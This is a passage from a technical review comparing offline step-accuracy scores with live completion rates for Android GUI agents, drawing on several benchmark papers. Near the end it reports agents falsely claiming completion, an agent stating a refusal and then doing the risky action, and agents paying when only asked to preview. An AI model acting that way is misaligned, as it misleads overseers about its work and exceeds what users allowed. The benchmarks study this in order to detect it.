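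- C measures the mismatch between the states the agent visits and those in the recordings. For each state and step, divide the probability that the live agent is in that state at that step by the state's share of all recorded steps. C is the largest of these ratios.

For example, if every attempt starts on the home screen and that state makes up 20% of recorded steps, the ratio for the first step is 1/0.2 = 5, so C is at least 5.

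#### Assumptions

The theorem requires the demonstrator's action to be valid in every recorded state. The wrong labels in AndroidControl break this condition, although filtering the data may reduce the problem.

It also assumes that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action. However, an attempt with only valid actions can fail if the app crashes, or if the agent takes a long route and runs out of steps. The assumption still allows for an agent that takes an invalid action, recovers and completes the task.

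Finally, every state that the agent can reach must occur in the recordings. Otherwise, calculating C would mean dividing by zero. This condition is hard for a phone agent to meet because a wrong tap can open a screen that no demonstrator visited. Since the state includes the history, a valid alternative action can also produce an unrecorded state, even if it leads to the same screen as the recorded action.

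#### Why the bound holds

The proof takes three steps:

1. A failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, so the probability of failure, 1 − J, is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the H steps. This is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.
2. In the recorded states, the average probability of an invalid action is 1 − M − η, because every valid action is either the demonstrator's or an alternative.
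3. The live agent is at most C times as likely to be in any state at a given step as that state's share of the recordings. Its probability of an invalid action at that step is therefore at most C(1 − M − η).

Adding this limit over H steps gives 1 − J ≤ H·C·(1 − M − η), which rearranges to the theorem.

#### A worked example

If tasks have five steps and an agent matches the demonstrator 60% of the time, then H = 5 and M = 0.60. We also assume that the agent stays on the recorded path and that each screen occurs at only one step. For example, a screen that the agent always sees at step 3 makes up only a fifth of the recorded steps, so C = 5 and H·C = 25.

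If the agent chooses a valid alternative 39% of the time (η = 0.39), only 1% of its actions are invalid, and the bound guarantees a completion rate of at least 1 − 25 × 0.01 = 0.75, or 75%. If η is 0.35, then 5% of its actions are invalid and the bound is 1 − 25 × 0.05 = −0.25, which is uninformative because a completion rate can't be negative.

Both agents would have a step accuracy of 60% on an offline test. With p = 0.60, the power rule predicts that each would complete about 8% of tasks.

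The theorem's bound is also looser than necessary in this example. If the agent visits the recorded screens in the recorded proportions, the chances of an invalid action at the five steps add up to 5 × 0.01 = 5% in the first case and 5 × 0.05 = 25% in the second, so completion would be at least 95% and 75%, respectively. The theorem gives lower figures because it applies the largest ratio, C, to every step. But the higher figures depend on knowing that the agent stays on the path, which an offline test cannot show.

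#### Why it cannot convert one score into another

To use the theorem, an evaluator would need C and η as well as M. Estimating η requires checking which of the agent's unmatched actions are valid. Estimating C requires knowing which states the agent reaches on a live phone, and an evaluator who has run the agent live can measure its completion rate directly. The theorem gives only a minimum completion rate, so low step accuracy does not imply a low completion rate.

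What it does explain is how step accuracy can mislead even when the agent never leaves the recorded states. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision and three possible actions:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's action | 20% | 40% |
| Valid alternative | 70% | 10% |
| Invalid action | 10% | 50% |
| Step accuracy | 20% | 40% |
| Completion rate | 90% | 50% |

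Agent 2 has twice the step accuracy but completes far fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues warn that training on recordings can cause this kind of change, and that the model may then lose alternatives it needs to recover from mistakes.

They therefore recommend a training penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, and they also test this on an Android emulator. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that if this divergence is at most κ in every state, C can exceed the earlier model's value by at most H√(2κ)/ρ, where ρ is the share of the rarest recorded state.

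This supports the direction of the argument, but the limit is very loose. With five steps, κ = 0.01 and 1,000 equally common states, C could still rise by about 707. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the penalty makes offline scores more informative in practice.

The theory is most useful for tasks with one step and one valid action. H is then 1 and η is 0, so errors cannot accumulate and the test cannot mark a valid alternative wrong. Yang and colleagues trained models on such a task, locating a named element in a screenshot. Scores on two recorded tests, ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, rose together during training, with a correlation of about 0.98 when the researchers left out the penalty. Neither test is live, but the result shows that scores can carry over well between sets of screens when each task is a single, checkable action.

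### Is the full-match rate a lower bound on completion?

Sager and colleagues describe the full-match rate as a lower bound on the true completion rate, because the agent may also succeed by routes that the demonstrator did not take. They cite a web agent whose success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% on live websites. The models in *UItron* also consistently scored higher live than offline, which the paper attributes to the freedom to explore and recover from errors.

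An agent that takes all of the demonstrator's actions should get the demonstrator's result, but only if the live app behaves as it did in the recording. A pop-up, an expired login or a rearranged menu can make the recorded actions fail. The agent might handle the change, but matching every recorded action offline does not show that it would.

The agent must also act the same when its history comes from its own attempt instead of the recording. On a live phone, this history often includes the reasoning the agent wrote at earlier steps, which can change what it does next even if all its earlier actions match the recording. For instance, an agent might write that it is about to save an alarm, and at the next step treat the alarm as already saved.

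Loose matching rules and wrong labels could also let an agent match every step of a recording even though one of its actions would fail on a live phone.

A higher average score in live tests does not show that these conditions hold. Let F be the full-match rate, g the share of fully matched tasks that the agent also completes live, and h the share of the remaining tasks that it completes live. Then:

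Completion rate = F·g + (1 − F)·h

If F = 10%, g = 70% and h = 20%, the completion rate is 25%, well above the full-match rate, even though the agent fails 30% of the tasks it matched perfectly offline. If F = 60%, g = 80% and h = 20%, the completion rate is 56%, which is below the full-match rate. The supposed lower bound is thus more likely to fail for agents that match many recordings, because they have more matched tasks to fail and fewer other tasks to make up for those failures. A direct test would be to run the fully matched tasks on a live phone and count how many the agent completes.

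## The same agents scored both ways on Android emulators

Four papers report both step accuracy on recorded data and completion rate on AndroidWorld for the same agents. The table shows some of their results. Agents can be compared only within a paper. For step accuracy, Lu and colleagues use AndroidControl with high-level instructions, Yang and colleagues use AndroidControl-v2, their cleaned version, also with high-level instructions, and Yu and colleagues use AndroidControl. Qu and colleagues average five recorded tests, two of which cover Chinese apps.

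| Paper | Agent | Step accuracy | Completion rate on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OS-Atlas-7B | 29.8% | 12.1% |
| | OS-Genesis-7B | 44.4% | 17.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7% | 22.0% |
| | UI-S1-7B | 68.2% | 34.0% |
| | AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 16.4% |
| | UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 33.0% |
| Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 13.0% |
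| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| | GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| | GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| | UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 65.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 30.4% |
| | GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| | GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| | GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| | GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |
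| Yu and colleagues | GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 15.2% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6% | 27.7% |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 | 59.8% | 54.5% |

In the two agents "with UGround", an OpenAI model selects each action and UGround, a smaller model, locates the chosen element on the screen.

### Similar step accuracy, different completion rates

Every paper includes agents with similar offline accuracy but very different live completion rates. AgentCPM-GUI-8B scores one point higher than UI-S1-7B on step accuracy but completes fewer than half as many tasks. GPT-4o with UGround scores almost the same as GUI-Libra-3B offline, but its live completion rate is 17 points higher. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is two points ahead of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking offline but completes only a quarter as many tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads Qwen3-VL-8B by less than two points offline and by 31 points live.

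Chance does not explain these gaps. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so a completion rate near 34% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. The difference between two such rates has a margin of about 12 points, and all four gaps are larger than that.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B may owe part of its high step accuracy to familiar data. In Qu and colleagues' tests on several sets of recordings, it scored 91.3% on CAGUI, a Chinese dataset that its own developers published, far above the next-best model's 74.5%. On HyperTrack, which is also Chinese, it scored 54.3%, the lowest of all the models compared. Since its accuracy varies so much between recorded tests, its low completion rate on AndroidWorld is less surprising. Lu and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, which is that its training rewarded individual actions and did not prepare it for long sequences.

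Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, which may have lowered its offline score. Qu and colleagues sampled models' answers many times at each recorded step and found that reasoning made the answers more varied and less consistent in matching the reference action. Reasoning lowered accuracy with one sample per step but raised it with eight, when only one had to match. An offline test with one attempt and one reference action could therefore underrate a reasoning model if many of its other choices are valid.

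### Correlations across agents

Lu and colleagues fit a straight line relating step accuracy on AndroidControl to completion rate on AndroidWorld and report an R² of 0.470, meaning that the line accounts for 47% of the variation in completion rates. This corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.69.

The paper's text does not give the number of agents in the fit, and R² depends heavily on which agents are included. A line through the six agents listed above has an R² of 0.54, which rises to 0.97 without AgentCPM-GUI-8B. Adding GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use to the original six lowers R² to almost zero, because these two have the lowest step accuracies (20.8% and 12.5%) but complete 34.5% and 27.9% of tasks.

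It makes sense to leave those two out because both have a tap accuracy of 0.0% in the offline results, probably because the offline set-up could not use the positions they gave. GPT-4o's live score comes from an agent that sees numbered labels on the screen elements and picks a number instead of giving a position, so its offline and live scores in effect belong to different agents built on the same model.

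Qu and colleagues report R² = 0.482 for the six agents in the table. That is the value for a straight line, although their graph shows second-order curves. A second-order curve fitted to the same six points would give an R² of about 0.76. The higher value isn't evidence of a stronger relationship, because a curve with three adjustable coefficients can fit six points fairly closely whatever produced them.

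Six points are too few to establish much. Their linear correlation is 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.96, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a nearly perfect one. Removing only Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking raises R² from 0.48 to 0.72.

Qu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.657, which compares only the order of the agents. In 11 of the 15 pairs of agents, the same agent scores higher both offline and live. But with only six agents, a rank correlation at least this high would occur about 9% of the time even if the two orders were unrelated.

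#### Seventeen agents under one protocol

Yang and colleagues' results allow a better test because they include both scores for 17 agents, and the team tried to keep the protocol uniform. Across these agents, the correlation between the two scores is 0.84 (R² = 0.70). The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.59 to 0.94, but this treats the agents as independent, and several are versions of the same model.

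Most of this relationship comes from the contrast between weak and strong agents. Six of the 17 have step accuracies below 50%, and none of them completes more than 30% of tasks. Among the 11 agents above 50%, the correlation is only 0.41 (R² = 0.17). The fitted line predicts that GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o with UGround would each complete about 35% of tasks, but GUI-Libra-3B falls ten percentage points below that and GPT-4o with UGround is almost eight above it.

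Chance variation accounts for some of the weak relationship between the two scores within the upper group. AndroidControl-v2 has 398 steps, so differences of a few points in step accuracy may not be real, and the completion rates are even less precise. Anyone using the offline score to choose between two good agents faces the same uncertainty. On this evidence, a difference of 20 points in step accuracy is informative, unlike one of two or three points.

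### Training on recorded actions

Developers often use an offline score to decide whether a change has improved an agent. Training experiments test this use more directly than comparisons between different agents, which differ in size, design and training data. The experiments start from one model and change one thing at a time.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. Offline reinforcement learning includes the reference history in the model's input and rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's actions. Their semi-online method differs mainly in that it keeps the model's own outputs in the history and counts later matches towards the reward for an earlier action.

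The table gives two offline scores, for AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, and two live scores. AITW-Gen is a set of 300 live tasks that use instructions from *Android in the Wild*.

| Training | AndroidControl (offline) | GUI Odyssey (offline) | AndroidWorld (live) | AITW-Gen (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 52.4% | 14.9% | 50.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 43.2% | 21.7% | 58.9% |
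| Offline reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 48.7% | 15.7% | 54.6% |
| Semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 56.3% | 30.4% | 70.2% |
| Supervised, then semi-online (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2% | 59.5% | 34.0% | 74.3% |

Offline reinforcement learning raised step accuracy on AndroidControl by 6.3 points but completion on AndroidWorld by only 0.8 points, or about one task. Supervised fine-tuning raised step accuracy less but completion more. A developer choosing between the two methods by AndroidControl score would have picked offline reinforcement learning, which had lower live scores on both AndroidWorld and AITW-Gen. However, the six-point difference between them on AndroidWorld could be due to chance.

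The training data included recordings from AndroidControl, so the model may have learned the habits of that dataset's annotators. Step accuracy on GUI Odyssey fell under both methods, so the gain did not carry over to a different set of recordings. On another 150 live website tasks, completion fell from 28.8% to 19.8% after offline reinforcement learning.

The semi-online results are less discouraging for offline scoring. Both versions of semi-online training greatly improved every score in the table. The best training method therefore also had the highest offline score on AndroidControl, but that score was misleading about the smaller differences among the other methods.

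An earlier project, *DigiRL* (2024) by Bai, Zhou and colleagues, avoided the problem by training an agent on live attempts. The agent first learned from offline reinforcement learning, then practised on many emulators in parallel while an AI model judged whether each attempt succeeded. It completed 68.2% of tasks from *Android in the Wild*, compared with 17.7% for the best earlier agents. Those agents differed from it in other ways, so live practice cannot be credited with the whole gain. Limited computing resources also restricted training to tasks from that dataset.

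### Limiting drift from the starting model

Yang and colleagues tested whether their KL penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, makes the offline score a better predictor of live task completion. They trained 3B and 7B models using reinforcement learning, with and without the penalty, and scored the intermediate versions offline on high-level AndroidControl and live on AndroidWorld.

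The training reward rose similarly in all runs. Without the penalty, however, performance on both tests fell while the reward kept rising, and the models' choices became much less varied. The training reward measures agreement with recorded actions, so it was a misleading guide to progress, although the offline test on separate recordings did show the decline.

Across all the intermediate versions, step accuracy and completion rate had a correlation of 0.76. The link was stronger with the penalty:

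| | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

This is the direction one would expect from the researchers' theorem about distribution shift and valid alternatives. However, the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker than the individual figures suggest. The reported significance levels imply about 14 versions in each group, and with so few, a gap between correlations of 0.89 and 0.63 could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.11). Versions from the same training run are also related, so if training steadily improves both scores, the scores will be correlated even if neither score would be much use for comparing unrelated agents.

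The size of the penalty also matters. Yang and colleagues compared several penalty weights on a 3B model. In the table below, "action-aware" fine-tuning is supervised training that mixes examples with and without written reasoning and gives more weight to the action than to the reasoning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Step accuracy | Completion rate on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 3.5% |
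| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning on mixed examples | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Action-aware fine-tuning | 44.5% | 13.0% |
| Action-aware, then reinforcement learning without penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Same, penalty weight 0.001 | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Same, penalty weight 0.01 | 51.5% | 21.7% |
| Same, penalty weight 0.05 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

A penalty weight of 0.001 gives the best offline score and the best live score. The offline score is much less useful in the fine-tuning stage. The three fine-tuned models score within about one point of each other offline, and their offline ranking is the reverse of their live ranking. The model with the lowest step accuracy completes more than twice as many tasks as the model with the highest.

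#### The effect of written reasoning

Removing written reasoning also lowered task completion more than step accuracy. When Yang and colleagues told their final 3B model to act without reasoning first, step accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.0%, while completion fell from 25.2% to 18.3%. A model also trained without reasoning had 48.7% step accuracy and completed 12.2% of tasks, about half as many as the original model completed with reasoning.

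Before reinforcement learning, the action-aware model lost even less offline accuracy without reasoning. Its step accuracy fell by 1.8 points with high-level instructions and rose by 0.2 points with low-level ones, but its live completion rate dropped by a third, from 13.0% to 8.7%. An offline test could thus suggest that reasoning is unnecessary even though it contributes substantially to finishing tasks. The live completion rates are low, and this drop amounts to only five tasks, but the direction is the same in all three comparisons.

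### Adding help without retraining

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAct*, gave agents a human demonstration of a similar task in the same app. On 251 recorded tasks, one demonstration raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 19.3% to 51.7%. In the route planner Citymapper, its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 69.4%. But the researchers left Gemini out of their main live tests because it completed few tasks in preliminary trials, despite the higher accuracy.

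The offline gain may partly come from agents copying the annotators' habits. A demonstration shows the agent what the app can do, but also how the annotators tend to use it, such as whether they search or browse, and an agent that does the same will match more reference actions. But Liu and colleagues' system also helped on a live emulator, where UI-TARS-7B-SFT, another agent in the study, completed 18.1% of 101 AndroidWorld tasks without it and 32.8% with it.

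Yu and colleagues provide a more systematic comparison. Their agents propose several actions at each step, and a second system predicts what each action would do and helps choose one. They tried three of these prediction systems. Code2World writes code for the predicted screen, a diffusion model draws it as an image, and their own "latent" system represents the prediction only as numbers inside a model. The table shows how each system changed the offline and live scores, in percentage points.

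| Agent | Code2World | Diffusion model | Latent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | −1.6, +1.8 | −1.9, −0.9 | −1.3, +7.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.8, −0.9 | −1.6, −3.2 | +3.9, +4.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | −8.6, +1.5 | −7.3, +0.9 | +1.6, +7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.5, +0.9 | −0.6, +6.3 | +1.5, +12.5 |

The two scores moved in the same direction in six of the 12 cases, no better than chance. Half of the live changes were only one or two tasks, too small to reasonably expect an offline test to predict. Among the six larger changes, the directions agreed in four. The other two still matter in practice, because someone relying on step accuracy would have rejected the latent system for GPT-5.6, although it helped the agent complete eight more tasks.

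The latent system has the best average result on both the offline and live tests. But the offline scores understate its benefit, which for Qwen3-VL-8B was 1.5 points offline and 12.5 points live.

### Harness effects on live scores

Completion rates depend on more than the model, so a weak correlation does not necessarily mean the offline score is at fault. The table compares the AndroidWorld completion rates that different papers report for models of the same name.

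| Model | Lu and colleagues | Qu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.0% | 13.0% | 3.5%, or 7.0% with summaries | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.0%, or 14.9% with another prompt | – | 7.8%, or 15.7% with summaries | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 47.6% | 30.4%, or 39.1% with summaries | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | – | 34.8% | 42.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | – | 66.4% | – | 15.2% |

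After each step, the harness has a model briefly summarise what has happened and adds the summary to the history for later steps. These summaries raised Qwen3-VL-8B's completion rate by 8.7 points and doubled the rates of both Qwen2.5-VL models. Yang and colleagues therefore list agents with summaries separately, and criticise an earlier project, ScaleCUA, for presenting such results as the performance of the model alone.

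Prompts can matter as much. Lu and colleagues report both rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differ by seven points, and the lower one comes from the prompt they used in their own training. UI-S1-7B's improvement is therefore 19.1 points over Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same prompt, but 12.0 points over the higher rate.

Papers also differ in what the agent sees and how long it may work. Yang and colleagues give their agents a screenshot and stop them after 20 steps, whereas AndroidWorld's usual limit depends on the length of the task. Yu and colleagues supply both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, following M3A, an agent design published with AndroidWorld. Their percentages also correspond to 112 tasks instead of 116, which makes little difference to the total but is another reason two published rates may not come from quite the same test.

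GUI-Owl-7B has by far the largest gap, at 51 points. It is a specialised model, and one plausible cause is that a general-purpose harness asks for actions in a different form from the one it learned. Its step accuracy on AndroidControl supports this explanation. Qu and colleagues, who use the prompt each model's developers recommend, report 72.0% with high-level instructions, while Yu and colleagues report 40.4%. The unfamiliar harness seems to have lowered both the offline and live scores.

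If all agents run in one harness, those that suit it badly will tend to score low both offline and live, which strengthens the correlation between the two scores without showing that step accuracy predicts skill at completing tasks. If the live rates come from different harnesses, the correlation can weaken instead. Qu and colleagues' toolkit does not run live tests, so their AndroidWorld figures probably come from separate evaluations, possibly with a different harness for each model. Replacing GUI-Owl-7B's 66.4% with the 15.2% from the other paper would reduce their R² from 0.48 to about 0.25.

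Liu and colleagues report 18.1% for UI-TARS-7B-SFT without demonstrations. This is well below the 33.0% that Lu and colleagues list for UI-TARS-7B, even though Liu and colleagues left out 15 tasks that people found difficult.

### How finely AndroidWorld separates strong agents

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are the most recent proprietary models among these paired results. In Yu and colleagues' harness, GPT-5.6 completes 61 of 112 tasks and Gemini 3.6 Flash completes 66. With the latent system, they complete 69 and 71. These results come from one fairly simple agent design and don't show the most the models can do. Qu and colleagues report 67.0% for GUI-Owl-32B, an open-weight model.

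The test easily separates the two leading agents from weaker ones. Qwen3-VL-8B completes 31 tasks in the same harness, half as many as GPT-5.6. But the test cannot reliably rank the two leaders, which each complete a little over half of the 112 tasks. Their success rates differ by 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 13 points if their results are treated as independent. Running both agents several times on identical versions of each task would narrow the margin.

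The completion rates of the three strongest agents in Qu and colleagues' table are even closer, at 65.9%, 66.4% and 67.0%, a spread of little more than one task. Their step accuracies range from 65.5% to 74.1%. UI-Venus-Navi-72B has the highest step accuracy of the three and the lowest completion rate, but such a small difference in completion doesn't show that the offline ranking is wrong.

AndroidWorld labels its tasks by difficulty. In the results of Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each complete about 70% of the easy tasks, but of the 18 hard ones, GPT-5.6 completes three and Gemini 3.6 Flash six. Hard tasks leave more room for improvement, so they could distinguish strong agents better than the overall rate does. However, 18 tasks are too few for this, since a lead of three could easily be due to chance.

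## Failures that appear only when actions take effect

A completion rate does not show why an agent failed a task. To find out, researchers read trajectories step by step, or put agents in prepared situations, such as just after a mistake. Many of the problems they find can't occur in an offline test, because the next screen is always the one the demonstrator reached.

### GraceBench and unstable success

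*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GraceBench, a live benchmark from October 2026 that measures whether an agent reaches its goal and how. It has 169 tasks in ten commercial apps, most of them Chinese, such as the video app Douyin and the map app Amap. Agents work on physical Android phones from screenshots alone and can take up to 15 actions per task. The tasks exclude payments, orders and account changes.

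To judge individual steps, the researchers needed to know where each action leads. They had an AI agent explore the apps in advance, then reviewed the resulting maps by hand. The maps contain 2,909 distinct screens and 3,116 transitions. For each task, the researchers marked the part of the map that leads to the goal, including alternative routes, so an agent can take a different route from a demonstrator without losing credit.

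An AI evaluator compares a video of each action with the map and gives the step one of four labels:

- On path: the action follows a valid route.
- Stagnation: nothing meaningful changes.
- Deviation: the agent leaves the task's part of the map or reaches an unmapped screen.
- Recovery: the agent returns to a valid route.

The evaluator also marks loops, in which the agent repeats steps without making progress, such as by moving back and forth between two screens. A successful run counts as unstable if it has at least one deviation or loop.

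Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short statement of the goal and once with step-by-step instructions, for 3,718 runs in all. They succeeded in 1,294 runs, 663 of which (51.24%) were unstable.

| What happened in the successful runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No deviation or loop | 631 | 48.8% |
| Deviation only | 351 | 27.1% |
| Loop only | 126 | 9.7% |
| Both | 186 | 14.4% |

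Some deviations may not be the agent's mistakes. The maps don't cover everything the apps can do, so an agent may have taken a valid route that the exploration missed, and an unexpected pop-up can also take it off the map. Loops depend less on the maps' coverage, and they occurred in 24% of successful runs.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Human experts labelled 3,487 of the steps without seeing the AI's labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.77 for recoveries to 0.87 for loops.

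The next table gives the results with short instructions. The loop column covers only runs that contained a loop.

| Model | Completion rate | Steps that deviate | Steps spent in loops | Deviations followed by recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 51.5% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.4% | 21.3% | 61.1% | 82.0% |
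| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 55.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.8% | 21.5% | 71.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 24.6% | 52.0% | 80.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.9% | 29.1% | 75.3% | 68.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 46.5% | 71.9% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completes the most tasks but recovers from the smallest share of its deviations. It may not be worse at recovering, because each model is tested only on its own deviations, and a model that avoids easy mistakes may be left with harder ones. Even among the 1,301 runs in which an agent returned to a valid route after every deviation, only 31% completed the task.

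The step-by-step instructions reduced deviations by about five percentage points but did not clearly change the number of successes (639, compared with 655 for short instructions). In offline tests, by contrast, low-level instructions bring large gains. GraceBench differs from those tests in covering different models and giving the whole route at once, but its results suggest that these agents rarely failed because they did not know the route.

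### Repeated actions and loops

On a live phone, an agent may tap a button that does not respond, see the same screen and tap again. It can repeat this until it reaches the step limit, whereas offline evaluation counts the same error as only one wrong step.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares agents that use the screen with agents that use text commands. In more than a quarter of the screen-based agents' failures, the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of steps.

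*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 purpose-built apps. About half of the 119 failures of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, were mainly loops, and one run had 38 identical swipes in a row. The researchers flagged three or more nearly identical actions in succession as a loop. They didn't use this rule for stronger models because it also flags harmless behavior, such as scrolling down a long list.

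In GraceBench, 65% of failed runs contained a loop. That figure is higher partly because it includes loops the agent escaped before failing for another reason.

### Stopping too early or too late

In an offline test, the task ends where the recording ends. Stopping too soon counts as only one wrong step, as with Agent A in the alarm example, and the agent can't continue past that point.

Jang and colleagues sorted 422 failed runs by how they ended. The runs came from five models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models received screenshots and a list of on-screen elements.

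| How the run ended | All tasks | Single-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Used all 50 steps | 51% | 14% |
| Stopped with less than about two-thirds of the requirements met | 26% | 38% |
| Stopped with at least about two-thirds met | 23% | 48% |

Jang and colleagues call the last group premature stops, but the categories describe how a run ended, not why. An agent that attempted all nine of a task's requirements and got only one wrong would still fall into this group.

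Some agents that reached the step limit might have finished with more steps. On tasks that require working out a user's habits from personal data, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50, so the failure rate on these tasks depends heavily on the limit.

Agents can also do more than the user asked. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on physical phones with 94 commercial apps. An agent fails if, for example, it makes a payment the user only asked to preview. A recording of the correct behavior would end before the payment, so an agent tested against the recording would have no chance to make this mistake.

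### Declaring success and achieving it

A live agent may declare a task finished when it is not. In an offline test, declaring success at the end of the recording is always correct, because the demonstrator has already completed the task. An agent that would have missed the Save button can still earn credit for declaring success one step later.

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on evidence that the intended effect occurred. Depending on the task, this evidence can be an email sent to the right person, a changed phone setting, a calendar event or a file with the required content. The agent's final answer counts as evidence only when the task calls for information.

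A record that an agent called the email tool shows only that it tried to send an email. A sent email with the right recipient is stronger evidence, because it shows that the agent completed that part of the task. PhoneHarness therefore combines several checks for tasks where one would not be enough. It reports that some of the remaining failures involved a tool call with no verified effect on the phone.

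PhoneHarness is also the name of a harness that lets the agent's model use text commands and outside tools as well as the screen. The model Seed2.0-Pro completed 62.1% of 124 tasks when it operated the phone directly and 75.0% in this harness. The gain came largely from tasks that benefit from tools. On tasks confined to one app's screens, the completion rate fell from 76.7% to 63.3%.

These rates measure verified completion, so they do not measure how many failed runs ended with a false claim of success. Li and colleagues look for "hallucinated completion" and stopping too early, among other failure types. They apply the same principle to safety tasks, where an agent may write that it refuses a risky request and then carry it out, so the checks look for changes made after the refusal.

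### Information lost between apps

A task may require an agent to find a price in one app and enter it in another. On a live phone, the agent must keep the price in its notes or history after the first app is no longer on screen. If it does not, everything that depends on the price can go wrong. Offline, a missing price affects only the steps that use it, and a reference history may supply information the agent would have failed to save.

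Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemGUI-Agent*, studied this problem on MemGUI-Bench, a live test of 128 tasks, 78% of which involve more than one app. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open-weight model, retained and correctly used only 30.0% of the information the tasks depended on. It completed 24.2% of the tasks on the first attempt.

The MemGUI-Agent system lets the model manage its own history. At each step, the model can save a fact word for word, replace a series of old steps with a summary, and describe the current screen for later use. With this system, the same model retained 46.8% of the information and completed 37.5% of tasks.

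On a 40-task subset, failed attempts fell from 99 without the system to 58 with it. Most of the drop came from fewer cases of the agent losing track of its progress or misreporting information it had seen correctly. Failures due to misunderstood instructions or unfamiliar apps changed little. The completion rates imply that the agent retried only tasks it had failed, so it made about 110 attempts without the system and 83 with it, and the failure rate per attempt fell from 90% to 70%.

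### Slow pages and pop-ups

Unlike a recorded screen, a live app can change while the model decides what to do. In an example from Sui and colleagues, an agent chooses a cinema from a list, but before the tap arrives, the app inserts an AI-generated answer above the list. This pushes the cinema down, and the agent opens a different item. An agent can make the same kind of mistake by acting on a page that is still loading.

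Slow models give the screen more time to change. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 14.7 seconds per step and Gemini 3 Pro 30.0 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds for Step-GUI-30A3, a smaller specialised model. Sui and colleagues identify delay as the main weakness of the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro often exceeded the 40-minute limit on long tasks. At its average speed, the maximum of 60 steps would take only 30 minutes, so these runs must have included slower steps or other delays.

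When a pop-up appears, the agent has to deal with something unrelated to the task and then resume. An offline test includes only the pop-ups that appeared during the demonstration, and they are gone from the next recorded screen whether or not the agent closes them. Sui and colleagues conclude from the AndroidDaily trajectories that strong general-purpose models usually go back or make a new plan after a disruption, while specialised models more often continue on the wrong path or enter a loop. *MobileBench-OL* tests recovery more directly by adding disturbances at random.

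### Noticing and undoing a mistake

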